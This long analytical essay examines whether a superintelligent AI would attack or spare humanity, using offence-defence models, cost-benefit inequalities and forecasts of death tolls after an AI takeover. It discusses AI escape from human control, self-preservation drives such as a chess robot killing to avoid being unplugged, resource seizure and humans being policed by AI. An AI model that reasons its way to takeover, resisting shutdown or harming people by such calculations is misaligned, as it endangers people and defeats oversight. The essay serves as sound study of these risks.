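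In much of this literature, the likely aggressor is the poorer party. Grossman and Kim quote Adam Smith's remark that a wealthy nation is the most likely to be attacked, and they note that the Vikings and Mongols seem at times to have lived purely by predation. The debate about AI, by contrast, usually concerns an attack by the richer party. The same models suggest that a rich AI might see humans as possible predators as well as possible prey.

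### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

The balance of offence and defence is how much effort an attacker needs, per unit of the defender's effort, to have a given chance of success. A higher φ for the attacker shifts the balance towards offence. The balance can affect whether there is a war at all. In the model of *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024), the game leaves a peaceful equilibrium when the balance moves from an extreme defensive advantage to an extreme offensive one.

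People who expect AI to favour attackers often point out that a defender has to cover every weakness, because an attacker needs only one. If a system has 1,000 independent weak points and each is 99.9% secure, the chance that at least one will fail is about 63%. Defenders may also have to obey laws that an attacker ignores.

*AI Safety Paradox*, an undated essay, argues that cheaper intelligence could reverse this disadvantage. If a system has a large but finite number of weaknesses, defenders can eventually afford to find and fix them all. For example, a $1 million budget would cover 1,000 fixes at $1,000 each, or 10,000 at $100 each. If the system had only 10,000 weaknesses, the lower price would leave an attacker nothing to exploit. The essay acknowledges that the argument fails if the number of weaknesses is infinite, or if costs fall greatly for attackers but not for defenders.

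The second exception is more serious for humans facing a superintelligence. Humans can fix only the weaknesses they can find, and a much more capable attacker may find others. Falling costs would help humans most if they had defensive AIs about as capable as the attacker. Those AIs would be outside protectors too, so humans would depend on the AIs' willingness to keep defending them.

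## What happens to that protection as the strong grow richer?

An agent that weighs only the resources an attack would use up against what it would gain has no more reason to attack after it grows richer, as long as it already had enough resources to attack. If a breach would use up more than it gains, the attacker loses by it whether it has three times the target's resources or a billion times as much. Growth still matters, because richer agents can usually find ways to attack that take fewer resources, and they have more to lose if a weak agent ever becomes dangerous.

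### Why the resource ratio drops out

Suppose a weak agent owns w and spends a share d of it on defence. An attacker has to spend k for each unit of defence, so the breach cost is kdw. The defences are worthless to the attacker, which wins only the rest of the property, (1 − d)w. By the local cost-benefit test, attacking pays when

(1 − d)w > kdw

Dividing both sides by dw gives

k < (1 − d)/d

The weak agent's wealth, w, cancels out because a richer target has more to take but also more defences. The attacker's wealth, W, does not appear in the calculation. The resource ratio, R = W/w, therefore has no effect on whether the attack is worthwhile.

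If the weak agent spends 10% on defence, the threshold for k is 9. At k = 20, the attacker spends 2w to win 0.9w and loses 1.1w. That loss is more than a third of its wealth at R = 3 and a trivial fraction at R = one billion, but the attack is unprofitable in both cases. At k = 5, the attacker spends 0.5w and gains a net 0.4w at any R large enough to pay for the attack.

| Share spent on defence | Attack pays if k is below |
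|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 1 |

The table also implies that a weak agent must put a share of 1/(1 + k) of what it owns into defence to be safe, which is just under 5% at k = 20 and about 91% at k = 0.1. In principle, some level of defence always makes an attack unprofitable, but when breaches take few resources, the weak agent has to turn nearly everything it owns into defences, and people could not live on what was left.

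The derivation treats a breach as all or nothing, so an attacker that spends less than the full breach cost wins nothing. The contest formulas instead turn effort into a chance of winning, so a smaller attack may still be profitable. With the ratio formula at m = 1, an attacker that spent 0.2w against defences of 0.1w would win two-thirds of the time and gain 0.4w on average. That makes the weak agent less safe than the table implies, but this calculation also omits R.

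The number k is one measure of the balance between offence and defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, cite a longstanding rule of thumb that an attacker on land needs three times the defender's force at the point where it tries to break through. If k were 3 for a whole war, a country would have to spend a quarter of its wealth on defence to make conquest unprofitable.

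### How growth changes the price of a breach

The simplest effect of growth is to give an attacker more resources for an attack. At k = 5 and d = 10%, an attacker that can spare only 1% of its resources needs an R of at least 50. Below that, the weak agent is safe because the attacker can't spare enough. Once R reaches 50, further growth doesn't change whether the attacker has enough resources to attack.

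Technology is a more lasting problem for the weak, because a richer agent can do more research into ways of attacking. Suppose k starts at 20 and falls by 10% a year. After eight years it is 8.6, and a weak agent that still spends 10% on defence has become worth robbing. Raising its spending to about 10.4% would make it safe again, so the early stages of the decline are easy to survive if the agent notices them. But by the time k has fallen to 1, the agent needs to spend half of everything it owns on defence.

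Technology can also raise k. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) studies the economics of finding and fixing software flaws. Attackers pay very high prices for flaws that nobody has patched. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for a way into iPhones. Such prices have multiplied as manufacturers have made their products harder to break into.

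AI has also made defenders' work easier. Mozilla reported fixing 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026 and credited Anthropic's model Mythos Preview with finding 271 bugs for one release. But Pesoli and colleagues expect the people who check, approve and ship the repairs to become the bottleneck. That would be a serious weakness against an attacker that did not have to wait for people.

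Attackers also choose the cheapest way in. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon figures in which attackers first got in through software flaws in 20% of breaches, stolen or misused credentials in 22%, and phishing in 16%. The relevant k is therefore the price of the cheapest route. Once tricking an employee into giving up a password is cheaper than exploiting a software flaw, better software no longer raises k.

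k can also depend on how much the defender spends. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that if $3 million is just enough to offset $1 million, $6 million may not be just enough to offset $2 million. A wall along a whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can walk around the shorter one. France left its border with Belgium outside the Maginot Line, partly because of the cost, and Germany's invasion plan in the Second World War took advantage of the gap.

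Their model of cyberattacks shows how this works for software. A system contains a fixed number of flaws, and the attacker and defender search for them independently. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If each side finds 100 flaws out of 1,000, the attacker can expect to have 90 that the defender has missed. If each finds 500, the attacker can expect to have 250. If each finds 900, the number falls back to 90, and once the defender has found every flaw, the attacker has none. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

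In the model, the weak can also stay almost as well protected when R rises enormously. Suppose each side has found 100 of 1,000 flaws, and then the defender's effort grows ninefold and the attacker's a thousandfold. The attacker now finds all 1,000 flaws, but the defender has missed only 100, so the number the attacker can use rises from 90 to just 100. The defender's absolute wealth matters more here than its wealth relative to the attacker's.

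This result has the same limits as the earlier argument that defenders could fix every weakness, and it also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. Even if the result holds, the attacker may need only one of the hundred flaws that remain.

### One method, many targets

Growth can also make an attack worthwhile when no single target would justify it. An attacker bears some of the costs of a breach only once, when it learns how to get in, and can then use the same method repeatedly. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) expresses the value of a cyberattack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and developing a way to exploit it.

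Suppose ten million weak agents each own 1 unit and spend a tenth of it on defence, leaving 0.9 for a robber to take. Learning to breach their defences costs a million units, and using the method afterwards costs almost nothing. Nobody would spend a million units to take 0.9, but an attacker that robs all ten million agents takes nine million, for a profit of eight million. The attacker breaks even after about 1.1 million robberies.

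The attacker in this example needs a million units to start, while each victim owns one unit and all the victims together own ten million. A group of weak agents can therefore be richer than its attacker and still lose, if its members all rely on the same defences and each pays only for its own. The calculation using k is right for such a group only if k includes what the attacker saves by repeating the same attack.

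Variety among the targets would protect them. If the ten million came in twenty equally common types, and each type required a separate method costing a million, learning any one method would bring in only 450,000, so the attacker would leave them all alone. Humans get some of this protection from having different institutions, but much less from their bodies or computers, because nearly everyone has the same basic biology and most computers run one of a few operating systems.

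Carlini and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why criminals have mostly ignored software with few users. A way into a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than a way into one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. They expect language models to reduce that cost, making less popular software worth attacking. In the example of twenty types, a fall in the development cost from a million to 100,000 would make every type worth attacking.

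AI may also increase how much an attacker gains from each victim. Ordinary ransomware treats all victims alike, locking their files and demanding payment, because tailoring the attack to each one would take too much human work. A language model can read the files and look for whatever the victim would pay most to protect. When Carlini and colleagues ran one on emails from the energy company Enron, it found evidence of an executive's affair with a coworker.

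In 2025 they thought language models were still worse than human experts at finding flaws, so they expected the main change to be in attacks on small and poorly defended targets. By 2026, according to Pesoli and colleagues, Mythos Preview had reported thousands of previously unknown candidate flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Being small has so far protected many people because attacking them was not worth the effort, and cheap machine labour removes that protection.

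### Better uses of the same effort

A profitable attack may still not be worth the bother if the attacker has something better to do. At k = 5 and d = 10%, the attacker gets back 1.8 units for every unit it spends, a return of 80%. If it could earn 100% by building mines or factories with the same resources, it would do that first. More generally, if the best alternative earns a return of g, attacking is the better use when

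(1 − d)w > (1 + g)kdw

Growth can raise g by opening opportunities that poorer agents don't have, such as industry in space. It can also lower g, because an agent usually takes its best opportunities first and is left with worse ones as it expands. A rich agent might begin with projects that return 200%, move on to those that return 100%, and reach the weak agent's property when nothing better than 80% remains.

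This protection therefore tends to delay an attack without preventing it, because it lasts only while the attack and the better project compete for something scarce. An AI with resources to spare can do both, just as Soares says it can harvest both the sun and the biosphere. A human billionaire may ignore a small profit because it would take up an afternoon. An AI that could copy itself might assign a copy to the job, which would then use computing power instead of the original's time.

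### When the attacker's whole fortune is at stake

So far, the attacker has ignored what the weak might do to it later. Suppose there is a chance e that they will one day cost it everything it owns. Humans might do this by building a rival superintelligence, for example. If an attack would remove that danger, it is worth an extra eW to the attacker, and attacking pays when

(1 − d)w + eW > kdw

As the attacker grows richer, eW rises in proportion to its wealth, while the breach cost on the right stays the same. At k = 20 and d = 10%, an attack on a target worth 1 unit has a local loss of 1.1. The attack becomes worthwhile once W passes 1.1 billion if e is one in a billion, or 1.1 trillion if e is one in a trillion. As long as e is above zero and does not shrink, enough growth will always make the attack worthwhile.

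But attacking can be dangerous too. Let f be the chance that an attack leads to the loss of everything the attacker owns. Robbing the weak might encourage others to rob the attacker, which is the precedent cost, or it might provoke some stronger power. Attacking then pays when

(1 − d)w − kdw + (e − f)W > 0

For a very rich attacker, the first two terms hardly matter, and the decision depends on which of the two small risks, f or e, is larger. If f is two in a billion and e is one in a billion, the attack at k = 20 is unprofitable at every level of wealth, and the expected loss increases as the attacker grows richer. Growth can also make an attack unprofitable even if it passes the local test. At k = 5 the attacker would gain 0.4 units from the robbery itself, but if f exceeds e by one in a billion, it should leave the target alone once its wealth passes 400 million units.

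Supporters and critics of the protected systems argument often discuss different parts of this inequality. Assadi and Barnett stress the precedent, which is part of f, and Soares stresses the danger of another superintelligence, which is part of e. Both effects grow with the attacker's wealth, so neither side can win by pointing out that a superintelligence would have a lot to lose.

A lone superintelligence has no peers on Earth to fear, so f would have to come from somewhere else. A commenter on Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), a post about how ordinary training methods could lead to an AI takeover, mentioned cooperation with aliens and the possibility that the AI is living in a simulation. An AI might worry that a more powerful civilisation would treat it as it had treated humans, or that somebody was running its world as a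 test. The commenter argued that such concerns affect the AI's entire civilisation, which has vastly more resources than humans need.

Nobody has a good estimate of e or f. At these levels of wealth, the argument requires knowing which of two probabilities is larger when both may be below one in a billion. There is no record of past cases from which to measure either.

### Does a trillionfold advantage make the weak harmless?

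The weak might become less dangerous to the strong as the strong pull ahead. If e fell fast enough, eW would stop growing and the whole-wealth motive for attacking would weaken. Cotra and another commenter, Ben Pace, disagreed about this in the comments on the same post.

Cotra thought a godlike AI might well leave the Earth alone, since it would give up very little by doing so. Pace replied that humans might build another AI that threatened the first, so the first would want to destroy their ability to build one. Cotra answered that the first AI would not need to kill humans or even stop them from building computers, because it would have far more computing power than anyone could assemble on Earth and could easily defeat any AI they trained.

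Pace agreed that an army of a hundred soldiers would be barely a nuisance to an army of a billion. But he was less confident that the same held for a smaller AI facing one with a trillion times as much computing power. Nine days later he added that the smaller AI probably would not threaten the larger one's existence. For his argument to work, he wrote, the threat only had to be a notably greater burden than killing all the humans, and he found that burden confusing to estimate.

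Pace's revised test compares eW with the local loss from an attack. If R is one trillion and the local loss is 1.1w, the threat is large enough to justify killing when e is above about one in a trillion. Cotra's claim that the larger AI would win easily is not enough by itself, because an AI 99.9999% sure of winning would still have an expected loss of a million times everything humans own.

The answer depends on how fast e falls as R grows. The next table gives eW as a multiple of the weak agent's wealth for three relationships between e and R. These relationships roughly match the ratio formula at m = 0.5, 1 and 2, if both sides put the same share of their resources into the fight and the winner takes everything.

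| Resource ratio | e = 1/√R | e = 1/R | e = 1/R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 1,000 | 1 | One millionth |
| One billion | About 32,000 | 1 | One billionth |
| One trillion | 1,000,000 | 1 | One trillionth |

If e falls in exact proportion to R, the motive to remove the weak stays constant however rich the strong become. With a local loss of 1.1w, the strong would never quite have reason to attack. If e falls more slowly, growth eventually gives them a reason, and if it falls faster, growth makes the weak safer. But the conflicts that the stronger side almost always wins are also those in which it can overwhelm the weak with the least effort. The advantage that makes humans harmless could also push k below the threshold in the local test.

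An AI could also reduce e by policing humans. The commenter who raised aliens and simulations thought a ruling AI could assign many small superintelligent police drones to each person and build controls into all their computers. This would use a tiny share of the solar system's resources and let people live in great wealth without being able to threaten anyone. A reply to Soares under *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly estimated that several AI police per human would not take much energy compared with keeping the human alive.

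Christiano thought even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience from humans. For an AI with a billion times humanity's wealth, w, a trillionth of its resources is 0.001w. Even if the inconvenience meant losing everything, a one-in-a-billion risk would add an expected loss of w. The total is 1.001w, slightly less than the 1.1w that the AI would lose by attacking at k = 20.

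If the AI had ten billion times humanity's resources, the same risk would mean an expected loss of 10w, and attacking would take fewer resources unless better guards reduced the risk further. How much the AI would have to spend on guards depends on how quickly extra spending lowers the risk. If each extra 0.01w made a disaster ten times less likely, the AI could grow a millionfold and keep its expected loss constant by spending another 0.06w. If each tenfold reduction in risk required ten times the spending, its spending on guards would have to grow as fast as its wealth, and a single attack would eventually take fewer resources.

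The guards would also have to work for a very long time. Pace doubted that they could contain humans for 10^36 years, his rough figure for how long life could last in this universe. In that time, he suggested, someone with a talent like the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan's might work out in their head how to program an AI, and then find a hidden way to run it. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster each year adds up to about one in a thousand over a billion years. For an AI with a billion times humanity's resources, that is an expected loss of a million times what humans own.

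A long future raises f too, because an AI that lasts a billion years has more time to meet a stronger power that cares how it treated humans. The AI also has more time to improve its guards. Pace's objection is strongest if the AI can decide only once whether to trust its guards, and weaker if it can monitor them and change its mind.

Cotra was more worried about the period before an AI became so secure. While humans could still destroy the data centres it ran on, an AI that had decided to escape their control would in effect be at war with them. She thought the violence might be on the scale of past conquests by technologically more advanced peoples. Christiano likewise thought it more plausible that a weak AI would kill most humans to win a conflict than that a very powerful one would, since the powerful one would hardly need to.

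On this view, the danger to humans could be greatest when R is small. Suppose an AI has three times humanity's resources and thinks there is a 40% chance that humans will destroy it. An attack with a local loss of 1.1w would remove an expected loss of 1.2w, so the AI would do better to attack. If the same AI reached a billion times humanity's resources and the risk had fallen to one in ten billion, the expected loss would be 0.1w, and it would do better to leave humans alone.

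## What would a superintelligence gain by destroying humanity, and what would sparing it cost?

The calculations so far used invented numbers for the gain. Several writers have tried to estimate how much a superintelligence would actually gain by killing everyone, or by using up the Earth without regard to who died. They put it at around a billionth of the resources the AI could ever have, or much less. Yudkowsky, who expects human extinction, uses a figure close to the one his opponents use. They disagree about whether anything would stop an AI from pursuing so small a gain.

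### Fuel and time

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares first argues that an AI could use the biosphere as fuel. He recalls, from a calculation he had not checked for years, that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times as much energy as collecting sunlight over the same area for a day. An AI could use that energy to think faster or launch probes sooner, which would let it reach some galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried them out of range.

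If his figure is right, all living things together hold about as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in ten days. The Sun gives off about 2.2 billion times what reaches the Earth, so a complete Dyson sphere would collect the same amount in about 0.4 milliseconds. The biosphere would be worth far more to an AI that had just begun to build, but by Soares's reasoning an indifferent AI would take it at either stage.

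Christiano replied under the same post that Soares ought to talk about quantities. He guessed that killing humans would add between a billionth and a trillionth to an AI's resources, and he called the energy in the biosphere a rounding error. He thought most of the gain would come from saving time. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable while industrialising it would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. He thought people who expect AI to advance as abruptly as Soares does should put the delay at hours or days.

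A month's delay matters only because the reachable universe is shrinking. Suppose, for illustration, that it shrank at a steady rate and vanished after ten billion years. By waiting a month, the AI would then lose one part in 120 billion, which is within Christiano's range. Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* cites a figure of about four billion galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could colonise. If each has a hundred billion stars, the AI would lose more than three billion stars.

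### A hole in the Dyson sphere

Yudkowsky estimates how much sunlight, rather than time, a superintelligence would lose by sparing the Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he answers accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster and who say that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky as seen from the Sun, so an AI that left a hole in its Dyson sphere for the Earth would lose that share of the sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77, which is the same share of his $170 billion and which Yudkowsky says he would not give a stranger.

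Commenters objected that Arnault does give money away. One estimated his gifts at about $100 million, or nearly 0.1% of his wealth, a far larger share than the Earth would need. Another argued that Arnault has to refuse strangers because there are so many of them. Giving $77 to each of eight billion people would cost more than $600 billion, whereas a superintelligence would have only one Earth to spare. A third pointed out that humanity would be asking to keep something it already had.

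Yudkowsky anticipated this kind of reply. He wrote that the comparison was only about goals in which a rich agent has no interest, and that Arnault could easily buy a $77 cookie if he wanted one. The objections are good evidence that rich humans have many small interests, but they do not show that a rich AI would have any. They therefore do not refute his narrower point that the size of the solar system does not protect anybody.

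Keeping people alive takes much less energy than lighting their planet. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or roughly two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. The same share of Arnault's fortune is less than a twentieth of a cent. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this figure in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another part of their online supplement. They answer that the AI would still have to prefer living humans to everything else it could do with 800 gigawatts. Similarly, most people could easily afford enough sugar to keep the nearest anthill well fed, but hardly anyone buys sugar for ants.

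They also think the Earth's share of sunlight understates the difficulty of sparing the planet. A Dyson sphere would probably be a swarm of separate collectors, and those closer to the Sun than the Earth is would orbit faster than the Earth. Keeping a gap in the swarm aligned with the Earth is physically possible but awkward. The collectors would also give off infrared radiation, which would cook the Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. And the AI would start out on the Earth, where it could boil away the oceans as coolant and turn rock into probes.

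### Sparing the planet, the people or their minds

How much an AI would give up by sparing humanity depends on how it does so. In notes for Redwood Research (September 2025), Greenblatt distinguishes three options. The AI could preserve the Earth's environment, keep people alive in shelters while it boiled the oceans, or scan their brains and run their minds on computers (uploading). The table combines his original estimates with figures he gave in the discussion below the notes.

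| What survives | Likely delay | Share of long-run resources |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's environment | Under a year, and at most about three | Probably under a billionth |
| Human bodies, in shelters | Under a month, and very likely under a year | Less than for the Earth |
| Uploaded minds | The time needed to scan everyone | Perhaps a trillionth, or less |

In the discussion, Greenblatt narrowed the gap between the delay from keeping people alive in their bodies and the delay from uploading them. He thought the two would be comparable, because either way the AI has to round everybody up before the environment fails. He reckons that a patient AI would lose far less by giving humans an entire star after a few decades than it would through the initial delay. With the figures used above, the AI gives up one star to support humans and three billion stars by waiting a month.

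Only the first row would leave much of human society in place. People in shelters would have lost their land, most of their possessions and probably their governments. An upload might not count as a survivor. Greenblatt counts uploading as death only if the person would object to it even after reflection. One commenter noted that an AI could store the scans and never run them. Greenblatt agreed that this would amount to death, but thought that running some of them would take so few resources that almost any motive to do so would be enough.

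Since sparing humanity would harm the AI's plans almost entirely through delay, the estimates depend on the AI being patient. If an AI valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of its future by about one part in 1,200, a hundred million times the earlier figure. Greenblatt lists impatience among the reasons why a small wish to keep humans alive might not be enough. He adds that an impatient AI would also have less reason to seize power and more reason to accept a deal. His other reasons are a race between AIs that cannot coordinate, and neglect. People and organisations seldom do things they care about only very slightly, even when those things would take little effort, and the same might be true of an AI.

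### From costs to death tolls

Greenblatt used these considerations to forecast what would happen if misaligned AIs took effectively all power, other than by trading for it under agreements they mostly kept. He expects that about half of the people now living would die, and he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He describes his post as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

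Greenblatt first estimates the risk from industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive fails for one of the reasons above, but lowers this to 15% because the motive might be large. The chance that the AIs have a motive and it doesn't fail is therefore 85% of 85%, or about 72%. He raises this slightly because the AIs might not want to expand quickly. That leaves roughly a 25% chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

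He then adds two smaller sources of death.

| Cause | Deaths short of extinction or in total | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction die | 15% |
| AIs that actively want people dead or drastically altered | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 25% of people on average | 5% |

The last column adds up to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which contributes another 26 percentage points and brings the total to about half.

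The argument depends mostly on the 85% figure, which rests on two different hopes. One is that AIs will care slightly about humans, perhaps because of how people trained them. The other is that someone else will offer them something in return for keeping humans alive. This might be an alien civilisation that the AI meets later, or a distant party that it never contacts. The second case is called acausal trade, where each side does what the other would want because it predicts that the other will do the same. In the comments, Greenblatt attributed perhaps 60% of his confidence to trade and 40% to the AI's own preferences.

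Readers who give less weight to both hopes get a much lower estimate from the same method. One commenter put the chance of an AI caring even a little at no more than 10–15%, with most of that coming from aliens. If 12% replaces Greenblatt's 85% and nothing else changes, the chance that a motive saves people from industrial expansion falls from about 72% to about 10%.

Christiano had reached a similar overall figure two years earlier. He wrote in his reply to Soares that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but that the chance was closer to 50% than 99%. He thought an AI killing people for resources out of complete indifference was possible but less likely than the alternatives, which were a war between AIs, a weak AI killing people in order to win, and an AI with some other preference that conflicted with human survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth in particular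 into a data centre.

In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares give no percentage for that chance, but they consider it overwhelmingly more likely that AI would kill everyone. They compare their book's title to a warning shouted at a friend who is about to drink poison. The friend might survive through some medical miracle, but the warning would still be right.

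John Clark Levin, who commented on Greenblatt's forecast, thinks an intermediate death toll is the least likely outcome. He gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures include futures without a takeover. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die. That number follows if the first two outcomes are the takeovers and the second kills about half of humanity on average.

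Levin doubts that people would let an AI boil the oceans around them. He thinks they would resist desperately, and either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the resistance. He also argues that societies hold up under strain until their defences fail, and then deaths rise very steeply, as when an epidemic overwhelms the hospitals. He compares this to air crashes. Most accidents kill nobody, and by his account about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle produce forces that kill only half the passengers.

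The analogy supports claims about physical force better than claims about motives. An AI that wanted a few million people as workers, or that stopped killing once resistance had collapsed, could leave any number alive. Levin's point about resistance is stronger, because Greenblatt's shelters, though they would take few resources, only work if people enter them willingly or the AI can move them there without a war.

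Nobody has observed a takeover, so forecasters reach these figures by multiplying or adding guesses. They also revise their estimates. Under Soares's post, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later cut this to about 20%. After publishing his 2025 forecast, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from about 25% to about 35%. One reader wondered whether anyone knew enough to put a number on the question. The figures are most useful for showing which assumptions people disagree about.

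### Would slight caring be enough?

A commenter on Greenblatt's post called it a fallacy to assume that an AI with a billionth of its concern on humans would give up a billionth of its resources to spare them, even if that were all it took. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. An AI that cared slightly about the Earth might likewise find a better use for every galaxy it could reach, including the one it would have to give up to save the Earth.

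Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring. Some people would give up a billionth of what they own for a cause, and would still give up that fraction after learning that they were far richer than they had thought. He agreed that an AI might prefer a world with humans in it, other things equal, and still let the size of the universe outweigh that preference. But he would not describe that AI as caring enough to give up a billionth of its resources.

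Simple formulas show how far apart these two kinds of AI are. Let x be the resources an AI spends on its main project and y what it spends on humans. One AI values the result at

ax + by

where a and b are fixed. If a is larger than b, even slightly, it spends nothing on humans. Another AI values the result at

(1 − s) log x + s log y

so each extra unit spent on either purpose is worth less than the one before. It always spends the share s on humans, however rich it is. If s is a billionth, its budget for humans would cover the month's delay in the earlier illustration about 120 times over.

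The size of the reachable universe also affects the two kinds of AI differently. Suppose an AI of the first kind values humanity's survival as much as a billion stars. It will not accept a month's delay that loses three billion. If the universe were a tenth of the size, the same delay would lose about 300 million stars, and the AI would wait. A bigger universe therefore makes humans less safe from this AI. It makes no difference to the second AI, because the number of stars lost to the delay and the number it would give up for humanity grow in proportion. So the argument that an AI would sacrifice relatively little by sparing us, because the universe is vast, applies only to the second kind.

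There is no agreement about which kind of superintelligence people are likely to build. One participant thought it absurd to expect a superintelligence to share the human habit of ignoring scale, since a mind with that habit would be worse at many other things. Greenblatt answered that an AI's preferences need not be linear or concern only how matter ends up arranged. For example, an AI might object to killing those who already exist. He thinks that even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Christiano observes that human societies would spend more than a trillionth of the world's income, about $100 a year, on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, or honouring gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

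Humans are the only known example of minds with power over much weaker creatures, and how much they show about AI is disputed. In another exchange with Soares, Christiano argued that observing one case of a mind that cares a little about weaker creatures should make it hard to feel sure that AIs will not. Soares doubted that people care about weaker creatures in the required way. He thought that if people could satisfy the wishes of a young alien species using few resources, they would rather teach it the meaning of friendship.

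A second objection to relying on slight caring is that the AI might care about the wrong thing. Suppose an AI spent a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". Yudkowsky and Soares list ways this could go badly in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people forever to the moral views of the 2020s, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Its other preferences might lead it to edit humans into something it liked better, much as conservationists might remove parasites from nature if they could.

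Christiano thinks this makes kindness sound harder than it is. In his view, most people who wanted to help a weaker species would notice if it hated their plan and try something else. He thinks the AI doesn't need to settle deep questions about what humans would ultimately want, as long as it avoids outcomes they consider as bad as death. By the end of that exchange, Soares had moved somewhat towards expecting a misaligned AI to keep humans and warp them instead of killing them. He had therefore conceded something about whether humans would die, but not much about how good their future would be.

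Christiano pointed out that a small motive can also lead an AI to harm people. An AI with a faint wish to make the Earth more beautiful, more law-abiding or better at curing cancer might satisfy it by replacing the inhabitants. Greenblatt answered that an AI could usually do what it liked with the planet and still keep the people somewhere else while giving up little. That answer doesn't work if the AI's wish is about humans themselves.

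A commenter on Nesov's essay described survival without power as a fragile balance, because an AI that valued humans a little less would let them die and one that valued them a little more would share power. Estimates of the resources needed to keep humans alive suggest a wider margin. If survival takes one part in 120 billion of the available resources and a real share of power means at least one part in a thousand, an AI could care about humans a hundred million times more than it needed to in order to spare them and still leave them with almost nothing. These estimates don't show how likely an AI is to fall in that range, and an AI that does not care at all falls outside it.

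### What a defence would have to add

An AI with no motive to spare anyone will attack even to gain one part in 120 billion, unless a defence would make it lose more than that by attacking.

If an AI would mainly save time by killing humans, a defence that slows the attack can remove the gain. An AI that would lose a month by accommodating humans and three months by fighting them does better to accommodate them. A very small risk could also be enough to deter an attack. In the previous section, f was the chance that an attack would lead to the loss of everything the attacker owned. If the prize is one part in 120 billion, the attack is a bad bet when f is larger than one in 120 billion, provided that the AI has no reason to fear leaving humans alive.

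We cannot tell from the published forecasts whether defences would achieve this. Greenblatt's forecast begins after AIs have taken effectively all power, when most of the defences are already gone.

Before a takeover, the defences are still intact, but an AI may have far more to gain than it would afterwards. If it must defeat humans to leave the Earth, winning would give it access to the whole reachable universe, so even a small chance of success could be worth almost any loss on Earth. The gain falls to a billionth of that or less only if the AI could reach space without defeating anyone and its only remaining reason to harm humans was to get there a little sooner.

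## Does instrumental convergence mean the strong will strike anyway?

Instrumental convergence gives a strong agent a reason to want what weaker agents own and to want them unable to threaten it. Whether it should attack also depends on the breach cost, which the thesis does not specify. The most serious difficulty for the protected systems argument is that people who had built one superintelligence could build a second. The first might therefore attack them to protect everything it owned, even if it had no use for anything they owned.

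### From a chess robot to a general thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would try to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they would be present unless something explicitly counteracted them.

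*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates instrumental convergence with a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. If a roboticist keeps trying, it has a reason to kill them, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so. More computing power would also help it win, as would money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

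Bostrom extended this to agents with a wide range of final goals and situations. He lists five intermediate goals that many of them are likely to pursue: staying in existence, keeping their final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, but people with very different aims do it to avoid trouble. His example also shows that obeying the law can be a convergent goal when somebody enforces it.

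An AI with a modest final goal would still have a reason to expand. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could keep using new resources to check that it had made them properly. An AI that cared only about its home planet could use resources from the rest of the universe to build defences around that planet. Bostrom expects expansion to take very few resources, because an AI that can build self-reproducing space probes needs only one successful launch.

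He also allows that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that can't easily acquire resources, or for agents that compete with others of similar power. He thinks that if a superintelligence is unsure whether it has powerful rivals, strategic considerations complicate the thesis in ways nobody fully understands.

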